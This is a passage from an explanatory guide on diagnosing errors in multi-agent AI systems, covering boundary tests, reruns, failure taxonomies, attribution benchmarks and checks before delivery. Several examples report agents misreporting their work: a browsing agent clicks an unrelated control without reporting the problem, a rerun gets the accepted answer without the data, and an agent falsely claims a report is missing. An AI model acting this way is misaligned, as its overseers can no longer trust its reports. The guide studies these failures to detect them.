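1. Move the cut so that both halves of the suspected dependency fall in one piece, here from the end of page 30 to the end of page 35.
2. Keep the model, the instructions and the number of pieces the same.
3. Run the old and new divisions several times each, and count how often the error appears.

If the error nearly always appears with the old cut and hardly ever with the new one, the boundary probably caused it. A shorter context can't explain the improvement, because the piece with both pages has grown from 30 pages to 35. If the error is as common as before, the worker or the aggregator is more likely to be at fault. But moving a cut by a few pages can't put facts that are far apart in the same piece, such as those about the barometer in the detective novel.

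The repeated runs are necessary because errors can appear or disappear by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even with the model at its least random setting. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

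If an error appears in 68% of runs, a single rerun will be free of it 32% of the time, even if the change being tested has no effect. Five independent reruns would all be free of it only 0.3% of the time.

A correct answer on a rerun doesn't prove that the original fault is gone. One task in the study asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The first run failed because the agents never obtained the weather records. A rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, but the agents still had no records and relied on general historical patterns.

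### Supplying the missing context

The second test keeps the boundary in place and gives the second worker the passage from page 29. As a control, another set of runs adds an unrelated passage of the same length. If only the relevant passage corrects the error, the worker lacked information. If the worker still gets it wrong, it probably can't use the information, and moving the boundary is unlikely to help. The added text should quote what the inquiry said about the repairs and leave out the conclusion, which the worker could simply copy.

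This test requires a record of what each worker received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with the agents' full inputs. An automated investigator found the faulty step in 30% of them, but only 19% when the researchers hid the inputs. Without the inputs, it is hard to tell a worker that never received a fact from one that ignored it.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar test for agents. The system guesses which step went wrong and edits the coordinator's plan or its message to another agent, for example by adding missing context. It then replays the run from that point three times, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. The guess counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edited instruction in at least two runs but make little progress.

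The share of inconclusive results ranged from 29% on the easiest set of tasks to 67% on one of the harder ones. In one case, the system told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable. A correction can therefore fail because the worker lacks an ability, even if the guess about the cause was right.

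Luan and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the right place to intervene matters. One guided correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2% of failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 6.9% for up to three complete reruns. The guided correction also gave the agents specific advice, so the choice of step may not explain the whole difference.

### Replacing the workers' outputs

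A third test replaces the workers' notes with correct ones:

1. Have someone write correct notes on each piece, in the form that the interface requires.
2. Give these notes to the actual aggregator.
3. If the result is still wrong, give the same notes to the best aggregator available, such as a stronger model or a careful person.

If the result is right at the second step, the workers caused the error, and replacing their notes one at a time will show which of them did. If it is right only at the third step, the aggregator caused the error. If it is wrong both times, the notes probably don't carry enough information, and the division or the interface has to change.

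Someone who has read the whole inquiry knows that the repairs are important and will mention them, so their notes test only whether the interface has room for that information. Each writer should see only one piece, so that the notes show what a faultless worker would have known to include.

Running this test on many documents and averaging the scores shows how much each part of the system loses. The table uses the invented scores from the earlier explanation of Xu and colleagues' product formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the score the system would have if only that row's loss disappeared.

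| What produces the result | Score | Share kept from the row above | System's score without this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal undivided work | 1.00 | – | – |
| Correct notes, best available aggregator | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correct notes, actual aggregator | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Actual notes, actual aggregator | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Eliminating the workers' errors would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.81, while a perfect boundary alone would raise it only to 0.60. Moving a boundary changes the length of the pieces, so the workers' share of the error may change too.

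The loss from the division is an estimate, because nobody can try every possible aggregator. Xu and colleagues define the ideal aggregator as the best within a chosen class of models. If a new model scored 0.95 from the same correct notes, the share kept by the division would rise to 0.95, and the actual aggregator's share would fall to 0.81/0.95, or about 0.85. The 10% loss in the table is therefore the most that the division could have caused with these notes.

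The order of the replacements also matters. A good aggregator might notice some of the workers' mistakes and score 0.70 from their actual notes. By that comparison, the actual aggregator keeps 0.54/0.70, or 77%, and the workers keep 0.70/0.90, or 78%. The two stages now seem to contribute about equally to the loss, so it's worth trying both orders before deciding what to improve.

### Running the pieces alone and together

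The fourth test suits software and other work in which each piece can be checked separately. For two changes, A and B, someone runs the same checks on the original program, on the program with A, with B, and with both. A check of existing behaviour can give these results:

| Original | A alone | B alone | Both | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | An older fault, or a bad check |
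| Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | A itself |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | The combination |

A check of A's new feature can pass only where that feature exists, so the results to compare are those for A alone and for both pieces together. The checks must be identical throughout, as the false signs of interference in STALE showed. If the combination fails, someone should also merge the pieces carefully by hand. If that merge passes, the aggregator made the mistake.

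The same comparison works for text. Each chapter of the island guidebook passes a check for contradictions, but the combined book fails. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole.

### What kinds of failure occur in agent systems

These tests require a suspected cause, and studies of past failures can help identify one. The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Problems of system design, such as ignoring the task's requirements or repeating finished steps, make up about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents makes up about 32%, and missing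 or faulty verification about 24%.

Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing one main cause seems harder. Luan and colleagues asked three annotators to choose each failure's main category from four based on MAST, and the annotators' kappa was 0.62.

MAST's categories describe what went wrong, which is only a clue to whether dividing the task caused the error. For example, an agent working alone can also repeat finished steps. Even the category for misalignment between agents includes cases in which an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning.

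A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 17 of its broader categories and about 81% of its 26 detailed ones. A team with its own agent system could learn a good deal by reading roughly 50 of its failed runs, though it would miss some rare kinds of failure.

### Naming the agent at fault

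Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

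The best methods in that study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do considerably better on the same benchmark. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
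|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little.

An early mistake can be hard to locate because it leaves symptoms in later steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps which steps used information from which others, then traces the failure backwards. It improved on the previous best accuracy at identifying the step responsible by 3.5 points on long logs and 4.4 on short ones. The last stage uses a model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, whereas Ma and colleagues'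 method tests this by rerunning the system.

The labels are also uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered 14 of them doubtful. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. In five of the doubtful cases, the problem was coordination between agents. In one of these, both agents contributed to the error, because the coordinator told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

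Definitions of the decisive error also differ. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the invention, because correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the check.

Experts who are free to mark several steps often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judge models can also attribute the same failure to different causes.

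Which agent is at fault may be the wrong question to ask about a boundary error. In the flood inquiry, the first worker wrote a reasonable summary and the second couldn't have known about the alarm, but a benchmark that requires one agent and one step has no label for how the task was divided. *AppSci-Bench* comes closer to having one, because it counts hand-off losses separately. Automated attribution is probably more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one multi-agent system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases.

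### Checks before delivery

Agents can't be relied on to check one another's work unprompted. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private information worked for different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to verify another agent's factual claim. The final checks therefore need to be an explicit part of the job:

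1. **Coverage.** Number every page, file or question, and record which part of the result deals with it. Wait for outstanding replies, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents often finished without them, especially in larger teams. Check any statement that something is missing. One agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, which was in the files of another agent it had never contacted.
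2. **Duplicates.** List the events and findings in each piece with their dates, and look for the same one under two descriptions.
3. **Names and values.** Collect every name, date, amount and unit with its location, and examine anything that has two versions. Include tables and forms. In one security exercise, a report named the right computer in its text but gave a decoy in the field that counted. Some differences are correct, such as a price before and after an increase.
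4. **Unresolved references.** Look especially near the start of each piece. Confirm that the target of each reference exists and is the right one, since combining the pieces may have changed the section numbers.
5. **Requirements on the whole.** Compare the combined result with the original request, line by line. The workers' instructions are no substitute, because they may have left out a requirement such as the page limit.

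A program can do much of the first check and collect the material for the next three. Someone still has to judge whether two versions of a name refer to the same person, or whether the whole document makes one argument. If the result is too long for one reader, dividing the checking can hide the same errors again, but one reader can still compare the lists of events, names and values.

To estimate how many errors these checks miss, someone can plant a few in a copy, such as a changed date or a deleted definition, and count how many the checks find. The automatic checker for ConStory-Bench, for example, missed nearly half of the planted errors. If a similar check finds no errors, that is weak evidence that there are none.
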